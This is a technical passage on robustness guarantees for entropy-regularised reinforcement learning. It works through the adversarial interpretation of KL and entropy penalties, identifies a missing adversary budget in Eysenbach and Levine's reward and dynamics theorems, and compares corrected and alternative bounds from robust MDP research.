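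After the adversary changes the rewards, both actions give a reward of 1.620, so the agent is indifferent between them. The soft policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α), so the changed reward, r(a) − α log(π(a)/π₀(a)), equals α log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α) for every action. Equilibrium between the agent and the adversary also requires this equality, because if one action still had a higher reward, the agent would gain by taking it more often.

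The agent's choice of policy still matters when it is indifferent, because the adversary replies to whichever policy it picks. If the agent switched to always taking the first action, it would lose 0.693 instead of 0.111. Indifference also holds only for the optimal policy. If the agent chose by a fair coin, the adversary would gain nothing from any permitted change, so it could leave the rewards at 2 and 1, and the agent would then prefer the first action.

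### From one decision to many

In a task with many steps, the limit applies separately in each state:

Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Δr(s,a)/α) ≤ 1 for every s

The reward does not affect which states a fixed policy visits. The adversary's total gain is therefore a sum of one-step gains, each weighted by how often the policy visits that state, and the adversary maximises the sum by maximising the gain in each state separately. As in the one-step case, the discounted return minus the discounted KL penalty equals the lowest discounted return over the permitted rewards.

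For the optimal policy, the worst case has a familiar form. It is

Δr(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where V(s) = α log Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α). This difference is the advantage of the action, meaning how much better it is than the state's overall value. The adversary takes most from the actions that look best. Brekelmans and colleagues plotted this for a small grid in which the agent earned 5 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for stepping into water. Beside the goal, the worst-case reward was lower for moving towards it and higher for moving towards the water.

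The indifference also holds in a two-step task. In the first state, the agent can continue, with a reward of 0, to a second state where it chooses between rewards of 2 and 1, or it can stop, with a reward of 1.2. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and a uniform reference, the soft action values are 0.9 × 1.620 = 1.458 for continuing and 1.2 for stopping, and the value of the first state is 1.337. The adversary therefore lowers the reward for continuing by 0.121 and raises the reward for stopping by 0.137. An agent that continues gets −0.121 now and 1.620 one step later, for a discounted total of 1.337, the same as an agent that stops.

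This is no accident. Subtracting the advantage from the reward leaves

r̃(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

and when the agent adds up these rewards along any route, every term cancels except the value of the starting state. All policies earn the same return under the worst-case reward.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, found this form of the adversarial reward for a broad class of penalties. They also proved that the policy that solves the regularised problem is optimal for the adversarial reward when there is no penalty. For the adversarial reward that comes from the KL penalty, every policy is optimal, so optimality alone doesn't identify the soft policy, but the max-min property does.

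### How the result developed

According to Brekelmans and colleagues, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee's 2014 paper, *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, gave the one-step version for the KL penalty, including the worst case and the indifference condition. Ortega later co-wrote the 2022 paper with Brekelmans. Eysenbach and Levine extended the idea to tasks with many steps and an entropy bonus. They describe their reward result, Theorem 4.1, as a simple extension of the older work on maximum entropy and log loss, and use it as a step towards a theorem about changed dynamics.

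Husain and colleagues extended the result beyond entropy to any objective that is concave in how often the agent visits each state and action, subject to a technical continuity condition. The best value of such an objective equals the minimum, over all rewards r̃, of the best ordinary return under r̃ plus a penalty for choosing r̃. Here the adversary chooses first and the agent responds, the reverse of the max-min order, but a minimax theorem shows that the order does not change the value. When the objective combines the original reward r with a convex penalty on the policy, the adversary's penalty depends on how far r̃ departs from r.

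Brekelmans and colleagues then worked out the permitted rewards and the worst cases for the KL penalty and for a wider family, the α-divergences, which is related to Tsallis entropy. (This α is unrelated to the temperature.) One of their examples shows that a policy can have the guarantee without acting randomly. The rewards are 1.1 and 0.8, the penalty has a weight of 0.1, and the optimal policy always takes the first action. The worst case still lowers the first reward by 0.05 to 1.05 and raises the second by 0.15 to 0.95. The agent is therefore not indifferent between the actions, and its guarantee is 1.05.

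Different robust sets can give the same objective. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with one from the work on twice regularised decision processes, which starts from a set of rewards and derives the penalty from it. The worst-case reward is at the corner of that second set, and every other reward in the set is at least as high for every action. The second set gives the same objective as Brekelmans and colleagues' set but covers fewer rewards.

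If the robust set can change with the policy, almost any penalty can also be made to look like protection. A designer could subtract an arbitrary penalty c(π) from the expected reward and define the robust set for π to contain only the reward r − c(π). The worst case would then equal the penalised objective by construction, so the equality is not evidence of robustness. The state-by-state limit for the KL penalty avoids this problem because it does not depend on π, so all policies face the same adversary.

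### The missing budget in Theorem 4.1

Eysenbach and Levine set α = 1 and use the entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. In their robust set, the adversary must satisfy

E[ Σₜ log Σₐ exp(Δr(sₜ,a)) ] ≤ ε

where the expectation is over the states that the policy visits. Theorem 4.1 states that, for some ε greater than zero, the lowest return in this set equals the entropy-bonus objective for every policy.

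The exact value is lower by ε. For one decision, let c = log Σₐ exp(Δr(a)), and let q be the policy proportional to exp(Δr(a)). Writing out the KL divergence from π to q and rearranging gives

Σₐ π(a)Δr(a) = c − H(π) − KL(π ‖ q)

The adversary's best choice is q = π and c = ε, which lowers the agent's expected reward by ε − H(π) to Σₐ π(a)r(a) + H(π) − ε. Summing over steps gives the same result for the whole task. The equality in the theorem therefore holds only at ε = 0. In the two-action example with ε = 0.5, the soft policy's worst-case reward is 1.813, while the entropy-bonus objective is 2.313.

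The gap arises where the proof replaces the constraint with a penalty. For a constraint g ≤ ε, the standard Lagrangian, here with a multiplier of 1, adds g − ε to the objective. Eysenbach and Levine add only g. Both versions have a minimum at the same worst-case reward, but they assign it different values. Without the −ε, the budget has no effect on the answer, because if the adversary lowers every reward by the same constant, the return falls and the penalty rises by that constant.

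Setting ε to zero makes the equality true, but with two or more actions, the set then excludes the reward the policy trained on. The constraint becomes Σₐ exp(Δr(a)) ≤ 1, and leaving the rewards unchanged would make the sum equal to the number of actions, which is more than 1. Every exponential must be below 1, so the adversary has to raise every reward. In the two-action example, the worst case adds 0.313 to the first reward and 1.313 to the second, making both 2.313. The soft policy earns only 1.731 on the reward it trained on, so the guarantee of 2.313 does not hold for that reward.

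A remark in Eysenbach and Levine's introduction is consistent with this account. While explaining that their dynamics theorem needs a modified reward, they write that the method is "not robust with respect to the reward function it is trained on". Read literally, this would mean that an agent can be robust to many rewards but not to the one it was trained on.

The paper's appendix draws a second odd conclusion from the same set, that a higher temperature makes the agent less robust. At temperature α, the set contains only rewards that satisfy Σₐ exp(Δr(a)/α) ≤ 1. If there are two actions and the adversary must raise both rewards equally, the smallest permitted increase is α log 2, which is 0.35 at α = 0.5 and 3.47 at α = 5. Raising the temperature therefore removes rewards from the set, and those that remain give the agent larger increases.

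With continuous actions, the volume of the action space replaces the number of actions. At ε = 0, the training reward is in the set if and only if that volume is at most 1. Measuring a motor's torque in different units could therefore change whether the agent counts as robust to the reward it was trained on.

### Two repairs

Brekelmans and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The constant α log|A| that separates the two objectives shifts every reward in the set down by the same amount. The limit becomes

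Σₐ exp(Δr(a)/α) ≤ |A|

which is the earlier KL condition with π₀ = 1/|A|. Leaving the reward alone now satisfies it exactly, so the training reward is on the boundary of the set. In Eysenbach and Levine's terms, the adversary has a budget of log|A| per step at α = 1, and the guarantee is lower by the same amount.

The effect of the temperature also comes out the right way round. The KL set grows as α rises. Near α = 0 it contains only rewards that are at least as high as the original for every action. At very high temperatures it contains every reward whose average under the reference policy is no lower than before. The table shows how the two-action case changes between these extremes:

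| Temperature α | Soft policy's return on the training reward | Entropy-bonus objective | KL-penalised objective | Taken from the first action (KL) | Added to the second action (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.982 | 2.005 | 1.831 | 0.169 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 1.881 | 2.063 | 1.717 | 0.283 | 0.717 |
| 1 | 1.731 | 2.313 | 1.620 | 0.380 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 1.550 | 4.991 | 1.525 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

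The entropy-bonus objective is above the return on the training reward in every row, so it cannot be a lower bound on that return. The KL-penalised objective is below the return in every row. It also falls as the temperature rises, so the guarantee covers more rewards but is weaker for each.

The second repair keeps the budget and accounts for it explicitly. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, mainly study a bonus for visiting many different states, but they restate the result for policy entropy as well. They point out that earlier versions left out either the temperature or the budget. In their version, the average over visited states of

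α log( (1/|A|) Σₐ exp(Δr(s,a)/α) )

may be at most ε. The guaranteed return is then the expected reward, plus α times the policy's average entropy, minus α log|A|, minus ε. (This is an average per step; to get the discounted total, divide by 1 − γ.) Setting ε to zero recovers the KL result.

Ashlag and colleagues give the worst-case reward as r(s,a) − α log π(a|s) − ε, but this formula matches their guaranteed return only with an additional −α log|A| term. In the two-action example with ε = 0, the formula as printed gives a reward of 2.313 for both actions, while the guaranteed return is 1.620.

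A positive budget lets the adversary lower one reward without raising another. With ε = 0.3 and α = 1, it can lower the first action's reward by up to 0.530 and leave the second unchanged. Its best choice against the soft policy is to lower the first reward by 0.680 and raise the second by 0.320, so that both equal 1.320. Both rewards are then 0.3 lower than in the earlier worst case. In general, a budget of ε lets the adversary lower every reward by ε on top of the changes it could already make, which lowers the guarantee by exactly ε.

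None of these corrections changes what the agent should do, unless the agent can influence the episode's length or some states offer more actions than others. In all other tasks, the budget and the switch to a KL penalty each subtract the same constant from every policy's score, so an agent that already uses an entropy bonus gets the corrected guarantee without retraining.

The guarantee is a lower bound on the return and does not imply that the policy is nearly optimal for the altered reward. If the true rewards are 1.8 and 1.26, the change is just inside the KL set at α = 1. The soft policy earns 1.655, which is above its guarantee of 1.620, but an agent that knew the true rewards would earn 1.8.

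### Working backwards from a set of rewards

A designer is more likely to start from a list of rewards that might be correct than from a temperature. Eysenbach and Levine show that, for any collection of rewards, some training reward makes the soft policy optimal in the worst case over the collection. They set this training reward to log π*, where π* is a policy that already solves the worst-case problem. This proves that such a reward exists but doesn't provide a way to find π*.

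They also propose a practical approximation, which is to choose a training reward whose robust set, at α = 1 and ε = 0, contains every reward on the list. The entropy-bonus objective is then a lower bound on the worst return over the list, and the agent can search for the training reward and policy that maximize this bound. Excluding the training reward does no harm here, because the guarantee only has to cover the rewards on the list. On random problems with five actions and five candidate rewards, the method averaged 91% of the best possible worst-case return.

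It can do much worse than that. Suppose the adversary subtracts 2 from one of the rewards 2 and 1, so the true rewards are either (0, 1) or (2, −1). The best training reward at α = 1 is (−0.127, −1.127), with a guarantee of 0.186. It leads to the same soft policy as before, whose true worst case is 0.269, compared with 0.5 for choosing between the actions with a fair coin. The approximation falls short because any robust set that contains both rewards also contains many others, and the policy must be robust to all of them. Raising the temperature to α = 5 helps in this case, increasing the guarantee to 0.426 and the policy's true worst case to 0.450.

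## The claimed guarantee against changed dynamics

The duality argument for rewards works because changing the reward does not affect which states a fixed policy visits, whereas changing the dynamics does, and a small change at one step alters everything that follows. Eysenbach and Levine therefore convert changed dynamics into a kind of changed reward, so that the duality argument applies. Their Theorem 4.2 is false as stated because, like their reward theorem, it omits the adversary's budget. A corrected version holds, but its guarantee is much weaker, and its policy-entropy term comes from a particular choice of robust set.

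### What Theorem 4.2 states

The theorem covers episodes of T steps without discounting, at α = 1. Every reward r(s,a) must be positive, and the next state must have finite entropy. To protect its return on r, the agent trains on a different reward, which Eysenbach and Levine call pessimistic:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) log r(s,a) + H(p(·|s,a))

The logarithm makes the agent cautious, because losing one unit of reward matters more when the reward is small. The second term, the entropy of the next state, favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an adversary to exploit. Suppose two actions give the same reward, but one always leads to the same state and the other leads to either of two states with equal probability. The pessimistic reward for the second action is then higher by log 2 ≈ 0.693.

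The robust set contains all altered dynamics p̃ that satisfy

E[ Σₜ log Σₐ Σ_s′ p(s′|sₜ,a)/p̃(s′|sₜ,a) ] ≤ ε

where the expectation is over the states that the policy visits in the nominal environment. With continuous states and actions, integrals replace the inner sums. The ratio is large when p̃ makes a previously common transition rare. Since the limit applies to an average over visited states, the adversary can make a large change in a few states or smaller changes in many. If p̃ rules out a transition that used to be possible, the ratio is infinite and no finite budget covers the change. A pallet that completely blocks the warehouse robot's usual corridor is therefore outside the set.

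Write J(π; p, r) for the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy at each step. Theorem 4.2 states that, for some ε larger than the policy's entropy,

min over p̃ of J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

The left side of the inequality uses the reward of interest and the worst dynamics in the set. The right side uses the pessimistic reward and the nominal dynamics, so the agent can maximise it without training against the adversary. A corollary replaces the left side with the ordinary return when the adversary changes both the rewards and the dynamics.

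By Lemma 4.3, when there are finitely many actions, the budget ε equals T times the average of −log p̃(s′|s,a) − log π(a|s), where p̃ is the adversary's best choice. If there are also finitely many states, the first term cannot be negative, so ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that the robust set is not trivially small and that training at a higher temperature enlarges it.

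### How the proof works

Let R be the total reward in an episode. An expectation under the altered dynamics can be rewritten as one under the nominal dynamics if each episode gets a weight for how much more or less likely it has become:

E_p̃[R] = E_p[ R × Πₜ p̃(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)/p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ]

These factors are called importance weights. The next step takes the logarithm of both sides and applies Jensen's inequality, by which the log of an average is at least the average of the logs:

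log E_p̃[R] ≥ E_p[log R] − E_p[ Σₜ KL(p(·|sₜ,aₜ) ‖ p̃(·|sₜ,aₜ)) ]

A second use of Jensen's inequality splits log R into separate steps. The average reward per step is at least its geometric mean, so

log R ≥ log T + (1/T) Σₜ log r(sₜ,aₜ)

This is where the logarithm and the factor 1/T in the pessimistic reward come from. The altered dynamics now appear only through the difference Δ(s,a,s′) = log p(s′|s,a) − log p̃(s′|s,a), which the bound subtracts at each step like a loss of reward.

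The rest of the proof follows the reward theorem, with the pair (a,s′) in place of the action. Eysenbach and Levine replace the constraint on p̃ with a penalty that has a multiplier of 1. In each state the adversary then minimises

log Σₐ Σ_s′ exp(Δ(s,a,s′)) − E[Δ(s,a,s′)]

By the same duality as before, the minimum is the joint entropy of the action and the next state, which equals the policy's entropy plus the average entropy of the dynamics. The policy's entropy becomes the entropy bonus, and the average entropy of the dynamics becomes the extra term in r̄.

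The probabilities in p̃ must also add up to 1. The proof drops this requirement on the grounds that adding a constant to Δ restores it without changing the objective, but the objective does change if the constant differs between actions. Dropping the requirement does not invalidate the lower bound, because removing a restriction on the adversary cannot raise the minimum.

### A test with a constant reward

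In a single-step example with r = 1, the agent has two actions and there are two possible next states. Either action leads to each next state with probability 1/2, and the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2. The pessimistic reward is log 1 + log 2 = 0.693. Adding the policy's entropy, also 0.693, gives J(π; p, r̄) = log 4. Since log T = 0, the theorem guarantees at least 4.

The reward is always 1, so the return is 1 under any dynamics, and the entropy bonus raises it only to 1.69. The corollary fails too, because under the corrected reward theorem, an adversary who can also alter the rewards can keep the ordinary return at or below 1.69.

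The discrepancy grows quickly as the task gets longer. If the same step repeats ten times, the return is 10, or 16.9 with the bonus, while the stated bound is 10 × 4¹⁰, or about 10.5 million.

The proof repeats the reward theorem's error of dropping the −ε when it turns the constraint into a penalty, which makes the logarithm of the bound too high by ε. In the reward theorem, setting ε to zero restored the equality but excluded the training reward. That fix fails here because each row of p̃ must add up to 1. In the two-action example, an adversary therefore cannot bring the left side of the constraint below log 4, so the set is empty when ε = 0.

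The proof also includes the claim that unchanged dynamics strictly satisfy the constraint for any positive ε. In the example, they do so only if ε is greater than log 4 ≈ 1.386.

The ICLR 2022 record for Eysenbach and Levine's paper shows no erratum. Ashlag and colleagues restore the budget in their own dynamics theorem and describe the earlier result simply as a lower bound.

### The corrected bound

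Restoring the missing term gives

min over p̃ of E_p̃[R] ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T − ε )

The corrected result can be checked directly. For any Δ, the log-sum-exp in the constraint is at least E[Δ] plus the joint entropy, so the total KL divergence is at most ε minus the total joint entropy. Substituting this into the bound after both uses of Jensen's inequality gives the corrected result. It holds for every ε that leaves the set non-empty, and it covers the ordinary return without an entropy bonus. In the constant-reward test with ε = log 4, it guarantees exactly 1, which is the true return.

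For a fixed budget, the correction multiplies every policy's bound by the same factor, exp(−ε). As with rewards, this leaves the best policy unchanged, but here the guarantee becomes much smaller. For Eysenbach and Levine's example of a policy with 10 bits of entropy, the lemma's minimum budget for a single step gives a correction factor of 1/1,024.

The budget must really be fixed, though. Lemma 4.3 lets ε depend on the policy, and substituting its formula into the corrected bound makes the policy entropy cancel exactly:

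log E_p̃[R] ≥ log T + E_p[ Σₜ ( (1/T) log r(sₜ,aₜ) − KL(p ‖ p̃) ) ]

This is just the bound from the first half of the proof, which does not yet involve entropy. If the budget rises with the policy's entropy, the extra entropy does not increase the guaranteed return.

The lemma doesn't show that the set is large either. For each action, the smallest possible value of Σ_s′ p/p̃ is (Σ_s′ √p)², which is at least 1. The constraint therefore uses at least log|A| of ε at each step. No policy's entropy at a step can exceed log|A|, so knowing that ε is at least the policy's total entropy doesn't show that the set contains anything. In the constant-reward test, the lemma's formula gives ε = log 4, and the set contains only the training environment.

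### A case in which the dynamics matter

In the constant-reward test, the return cannot depend on the dynamics. A two-step task shows how useful the bound is when the return does depend on them. The first step gives a reward of 1 and leads to a good state with probability 0.9 or a bad state with probability 0.1. The second step gives a reward of 9 in the good state and 1 in the bad state, and then the episode ends. Each step has two actions with identical effects, and the agent chooses between them with equal probability.

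Take ε = log 8. The second step uses at least log 2 of this, because there are two actions, which leaves log 4 for the first step. If x is the altered probability of reaching the good state, the adversary must satisfy

0.9/x + 0.1/(1−x) ≤ 2

The solutions range from x = 0.5 to x = 0.9, and the adversary's best choice is x = 0.5. The adversary can make the outcome much less predictable but cannot make the good state more likely.

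| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected return in the nominal environment | 9.20 |
| Lowest expected return in the robust set | 6.00 |
| Lower bound at x = 0.5 after the first use of Jensen's inequality | 5.89 |
| Lower bound at x = 0.5 after both uses | 3.72 |
| Theorem 4.2 with the budget restored | 3.72 |
| Theorem 4.2 as stated | 29.76 |

The stated bound is impossible because it exceeds the maximum return of an episode, which is 10, or 11.4 with the entropy bonus. The corrected bound is valid but more than a third lower than the true worst case. Nearly all of this gap comes from the second use of Jensen's inequality, which replaces the arithmetic mean of the rewards with the geometric mean.

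The same step makes the bound almost useless when rewards are sparse. If an agent earns 0.01 at each of nine steps and 10 at the last, its total reward is 10.09. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean reduces this total to 0.20, even if the adversary changes nothing.

### Where the policy entropy comes from

The bound after the first use of Jensen's inequality contains a KL divergence between the old and new dynamics and no policy entropy. It is already a robustness guarantee. For all p̃ whose total expected KL divergence from p is at most κ,

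E_p̃[R] ≥ exp( E_p[log R] − κ )

This holds for every policy, random or not. Maximising it would mean maximising the expected logarithm of the agent's nominal return, with no bonus for acting unpredictably.

Entropy appears only because Theorem 4.2 defines its set differently. The constraint sums over all actions, including those the agent never takes, so a larger change to one action leaves less of the budget for the others. If the agent is predictable, an adversary can use almost the entire budget on the action the agent usually takes, but it has to divide the budget among several actions if the agent varies its choices.

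In the two-step task, suppose the agent always takes the same action at the first step. The adversary then gives the unused action the dynamics that contribute least to the sum, 1.6, and has 2.4 left for the action the agent takes. This lets it lower the probability of the good state to 0.403, for an expected return of 5.23, compared with 6.00 for the agent that flips a coin. So random actions protect the agent against this adversary. If each action instead had its own limit of 2, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.5 for either action, and both agents would get 6.00.

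Whether entropy helps therefore depends on whether a realistic disturbance has a budget shared across actions. It's hard to see why a new warehouse floor would have one, since making one manoeuvre slippery doesn't make the others safer.

### The linear-Gaussian example

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the robust set with a one-dimensional system in which states and actions lie between −10 and 10. The next state is normally distributed with mean As + Ba, where A and B are constants, and standard deviation 1. The reward is s². The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the mean by β. The noise is the same everywhere, so the agent can ignore its constant entropy, and the pessimistic reward becomes (2/T) log|s|.

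According to the appendix, each step uses β²/2 + log(8√π) + log 20 of the budget, or β²/2 + 5.65. The constant is wrong because of arithmetic slips. Redoing the integral, and ignoring the edges of the state range as the appendix does, gives β²/2 + log √(8π) + log 20, or β²/2 + 4.61. A budget of 5.5 per step therefore allows a shift of up to 1.34, while the printed formula would allow none.

Eysenbach and Levine point out that the adversary must choose noisier dynamics, because a shift without extra noise would have an infinite penalty. The set of allowed dynamics can even exclude the environment in which the agent trained. If nothing changes, the ratio p/p̃ is 1 everywhere, and its integral over the ranges of actions and states is 20 × 20 = 400. Unchanged dynamics therefore use log 400 = 5.99 of the budget. A budget of 5.5 covers a system with twice the variance and a shifted mean, but not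 the original system.

The penalty depends on how much of the state space the adversary disturbs. The result therefore depends on the units of measurement, as the reward theorem does when actions are continuous.

Under the corrected bound, the guarantee decays quickly. Even if the agent chooses uniformly among all actions, its entropy is only 3.00, and the noise adds 1.42, for a total of 4.42. A shift of β = 1 uses 5.11 of the budget, which exceeds that total by log 2, so the guarantee halves at every step and falls by a factor of 1,024 over ten steps. The plain KL bound for the same disturbance loses a factor of √2 per step, or 32 over ten steps, and doesn't require the agent to act randomly.

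### Using the theorem in practice

Eysenbach and Levine interpret their result in two ways. First, a designer who wants robustness can train on the pessimistic reward. Second, anyone who already uses maximum-entropy training is implicitly solving a robust problem for some other reward. Both interpretations still hold after the correction, but each has a consequence that makes it less attractive.

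Under the first reading, the factor 1/T makes the task reward very small compared with the entropy bonus. Multiplying the objective by T shows that the agent is maximising Σₜ log r at a temperature of T. Suppose a choice between rewards of 2 and 1 repeats for ten steps and does not affect the state. The optimal policy on the pessimistic reward picks the better action with probability 2^0.1/(2^0.1 + 1) = 0.517 and earns 15.2 on average, out of a possible 20. Over 100 steps, the probability falls to 0.502. Eysenbach and Levine say that robustness requires a relatively large entropy coefficient, but here the coefficient has to grow in proportion to the length of the task.

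The second reading uses the same calculation in reverse. If an agent trains on r̄ at temperature α and the noise is the same everywhere, the guarantee implicitly covers a reward proportional to exp(T r̄/α). With T = 10 steps and α = 1, training rewards of 2 and 1 correspond to covered rewards that differ by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. A guarantee for a reward that exaggerates differences this much may have little bearing on the return the designer cares about.

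Eysenbach and Levine note that their robust set differs from the sets used in most earlier work, such as those defined by a limit on the KL divergence, and that the method may not be robust in those more standard senses. They also list as a limitation that the pessimistic reward contains the entropy of the dynamics. When noise differs from state to state, computing that entropy requires a good model of the environment, which the agent often doesn't have.

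### A bound that uses state entropy

Ashlag and colleagues obtain a bound of the same general form, but with the entropy of the states that the agent visits instead of the entropy of its actions. Let d(s) be the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s under the nominal dynamics, d̃(s) the share under the altered dynamics, and S the number of states. Their Theorem 3.3 uses the set

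α log( (1/S) Σ_s (d(s)/d̃(s))^(1/α) ) ≤ ε

and guarantees that the average reward under any dynamics in it is at least

exp( E[log r] + α(H(d) − log S) − ε )

where the expectation is under the nominal dynamics. (The printed theorem sometimes uses the same symbol for the nominal and altered dynamics, but its derivation leads to this reading.)

The proof again uses importance weights and Jensen's inequality, but it weights states instead of whole episodes, so it needs no product over time steps. The agent follows the same policy before and after the change, so the probability of each action in a given state cancels, leaving only d̃(s)/d(s). The last step applies the reward result for state entropy, with the budget included.

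This version passes the constant-reward test. With r = 1, the guarantee is exp(α(H(d) − log S) − ε), which is at most 1. Unchanged dynamics make every ratio 1 and use none of the budget, so the training environment is always in the set. The set grows with the temperature, as it should. When α is near 0, it contains only dynamics that keep the share of time in every state at or above exp(−ε) times its former value. Higher temperatures allow a larger drop in some states if changes in other states offset it.

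The two-step task allows a direct comparison of the bounds if the average over both steps replaces the discounted average. At α = 1 and ε = 0, the state-visit set allows the same range of probabilities for the good state, from 0.5 to 0.9. The state-entropy bound guarantees a total of 4.22 and the corrected Theorem 4.2 guarantees 3.72, while the true worst case is 6.00. The state-entropy bound is below the true worst case because it uses the logarithm of the reward and because the agent visits the states unevenly, spending only a twentieth of its time in the bad state.

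Adding a policy-entropy bonus at the same temperature makes this bound worse. Because the weights do not depend on the action, the robust set stays the same, while the guarantee picks up an extra term:

α( E[H(π(·|s))] − log|A| )

This term is zero if the agent chooses uniformly at random and negative otherwise. For an agent in the two-step task that always takes the same action, it halves the guarantee to 2.11, although the lowest return in the set is still 6.00. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that their bound is tight, so a looser bound does not prove that policy entropy does harm. They accept that policy entropy may help in some settings.

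Ashlag and colleagues consider it an advantage that the set describes where the agent ends up instead of abstract changes in transition probabilities. But to check whether the set covers a particular change, a designer must work out how the policy would behave after it. The bound still excludes some obvious disturbances. If a pallet occupies a square that the robot used to cross, the robot's share of time there falls to zero and the ratio is infinite. In the same paper, Ashlag and colleagues prove that no penalty of this kind can exactly equal the worst-case return over changed dynamics, so it can at best give a lower bound.

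### A continuous-time guarantee

Another problem is that bounds like Theorem 4.2 depend on how often the agent acts. If a robot makes two decisions per second instead of one, each minute of work contains twice as many steps. The total entropy and the budget needed to keep the robust set non-empty both roughly double, even if the warehouse and the robot's behaviour have not meaningfully changed.

Cao, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Regularization Improves Policy Robustness in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by working in continuous time, where there is no fixed interval between decisions. They prove that maximising an entropy-regularised objective maximises a lower bound on a worst-case problem in which an adversary alters rewards and transitions together. Their guarantees do not depend on how often the agent acts, and they describe them as the first robustness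 guarantees for entropy-regularised decision processes in continuous time.

Their bound also has no entropy term for the distribution of states, a term they call intractable in earlier discrete-time work. An agent using Theorem 4.2 needs to know the entropy of the next state, and one using the state-entropy bound has to estimate how evenly it visits the whole state space. An agent can calculate the entropy of its own policy much more easily, because it already knows the probability of each action.

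Cao and colleagues characterise the robust sets analytically and prove that these sets expand as the regularisation becomes stronger. They take this to justify the observation that more entropy makes agents more robust. But in the corrected Theorem 4.2, every additional unit of budget divides the guaranteed return by e, so an agent can be protected against more disturbances and still be guaranteed a lower return under each of them.

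## The case that worst-case dynamics need other tools

Researchers who study robust Markov decision processes, which model states, actions, rewards and transitions when some of the values are uncertain, first specify which dynamics might occur and then look for the policy with the best worst-case return over that set. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) object that work on entropy treats robustness as a side effect of regularisation instead of the goal. They call Eysenbach and Levine's link between entropy and robustness to changed dynamics weak, and note that it applies only to particular sets of dynamics. Mai and Jaillet go further in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, starting from the premise that soft policies are themselves sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities.

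Most of this work assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary chooses the dynamics separately for each state or each state-action pair. The agent can then solve for the worst case one state at a time. Without an assumption like this, the problem can be NP-hard.

### A constant reward rules out an exact match

Ashlag and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem in a few lines. Suppose some penalty Ω(π,p) depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics, and suppose some robust set of dynamics makes the following true for every reward:

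min over p̃ of E_p̃[return] = E_p[return] + Ω(π,p)

Now let the reward be the same number c at every step. The agent earns c/(1−γ) whatever the dynamics, so the two expectations are equal and Ω(π,p) has to be zero. This holds for every policy and every nominal environment, so the penalty is zero everywhere. No choice of robust set avoids this, even if the set depends on both π and p.

For any kind of entropy, the theorem rules out the exact equality that the KL penalty achieves for changed rewards. It still allows lower bounds, such as the corrected Theorem 4.2, and penalties that depend on the reward.

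It also leaves open whether the soft policy is the best policy against some set of dynamics, since under a constant reward every policy is optimal, including the soft one. A scaling argument answers most of this question. If every reward is ten times as large, the worst-case return over a fixed set of dynamics is ten times as large for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The soft policy changes, because larger rewards have the same effect as a lower temperature. Unless several policies tie for the best, the soft policy at a fixed temperature therefore cannot be the best policy for a fixed set of dynamics at every reward scale.

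### Penalties that depend on the value function

Derman and colleagues bring the reward in through the value function V. In each state, their adversary may add a vector of length at most ε_r to the rewards and a vector of length at most ε_p to the transition probabilities. (Length means the Euclidean norm ‖·‖, the square root of the sum of squares.) These changes alter the agent's value in state s by

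Σₐ π(a|s) Δr(a) + γ Σₐ Σ_s′ π(a|s) V(s′) Δp(s′|a)

To make the first sum as low as possible, the adversary points Δr directly away from π, which gives −ε_r‖π‖. In the second sum, Δp multiplies the products π(a|s)V(s′). Together these have length ‖π‖‖V‖, so the lowest value is −γε_p‖π‖‖V‖. The worst case therefore subtracts

‖π(·|s)‖ ( ε_r + γ ε_p ‖V‖ )

from the ordinary update. The penalty depends on both the policy and the value function, hence "twice regularised". It also saves a great deal of time. On a 5 × 5 grid, Derman and colleagues computed a policy in 0.03 seconds, against 0.01 seconds for ordinary planning and about 100 seconds for a robust planner that ran a numerical search at every update.

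A small example shows why the value function matters. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the adversary can move 0.2 of the probability from one to the other, a change of length 0.283. In one task both states are worth 5. In another they are worth 9 and 1. Leaving out the discount, and supposing that the agent always takes this action:

| | Both states worth 5 | States worth 9 and 1 |
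|---|---|---|
| Expected value before the change | 5 | 5 |
| Most the adversary can take | 0 | 1.6 |
| Penalty based on ‖V‖ | 2.0 | 2.56 |
| Penalty based on the spread of V | 0 | 1.6 |

Any policy has the same entropy in both tasks, so an entropy term cannot distinguish them. The penalty based on ‖V‖ is larger in the risky task, but it is too large in both. It should be zero in the first task, because the dynamics make no difference there.

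Derman and colleagues' penalty thus fails the constant-reward test too. With 25 states, a reward of 1 at every step, γ = 0.9 and ε_p = 0.01, the true value is 10 under any dynamics, but the penalized value of a deterministic policy is 6.9. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the error to the norm ball, which contains "dynamics" whose probabilities do not add up to 1. In the 25-state example, the adversary removes 5% of the probability at each step, as if the agent sometimes vanished.

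Requiring the changes in probability to sum to zero replaces ‖V‖ with the distance from V to the nearest constant, min over c of ‖V − c‖. This distance is the spread in the last row of the table, and it matches the true loss as long as no probability becomes negative. With the Euclidean norm, the nearest constant is the average of V. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) shows that when the adversary's limit is on the largest change to any single probability, the nearest constant is the median of V, and the spread is the sum of the distances of V's values from that median.

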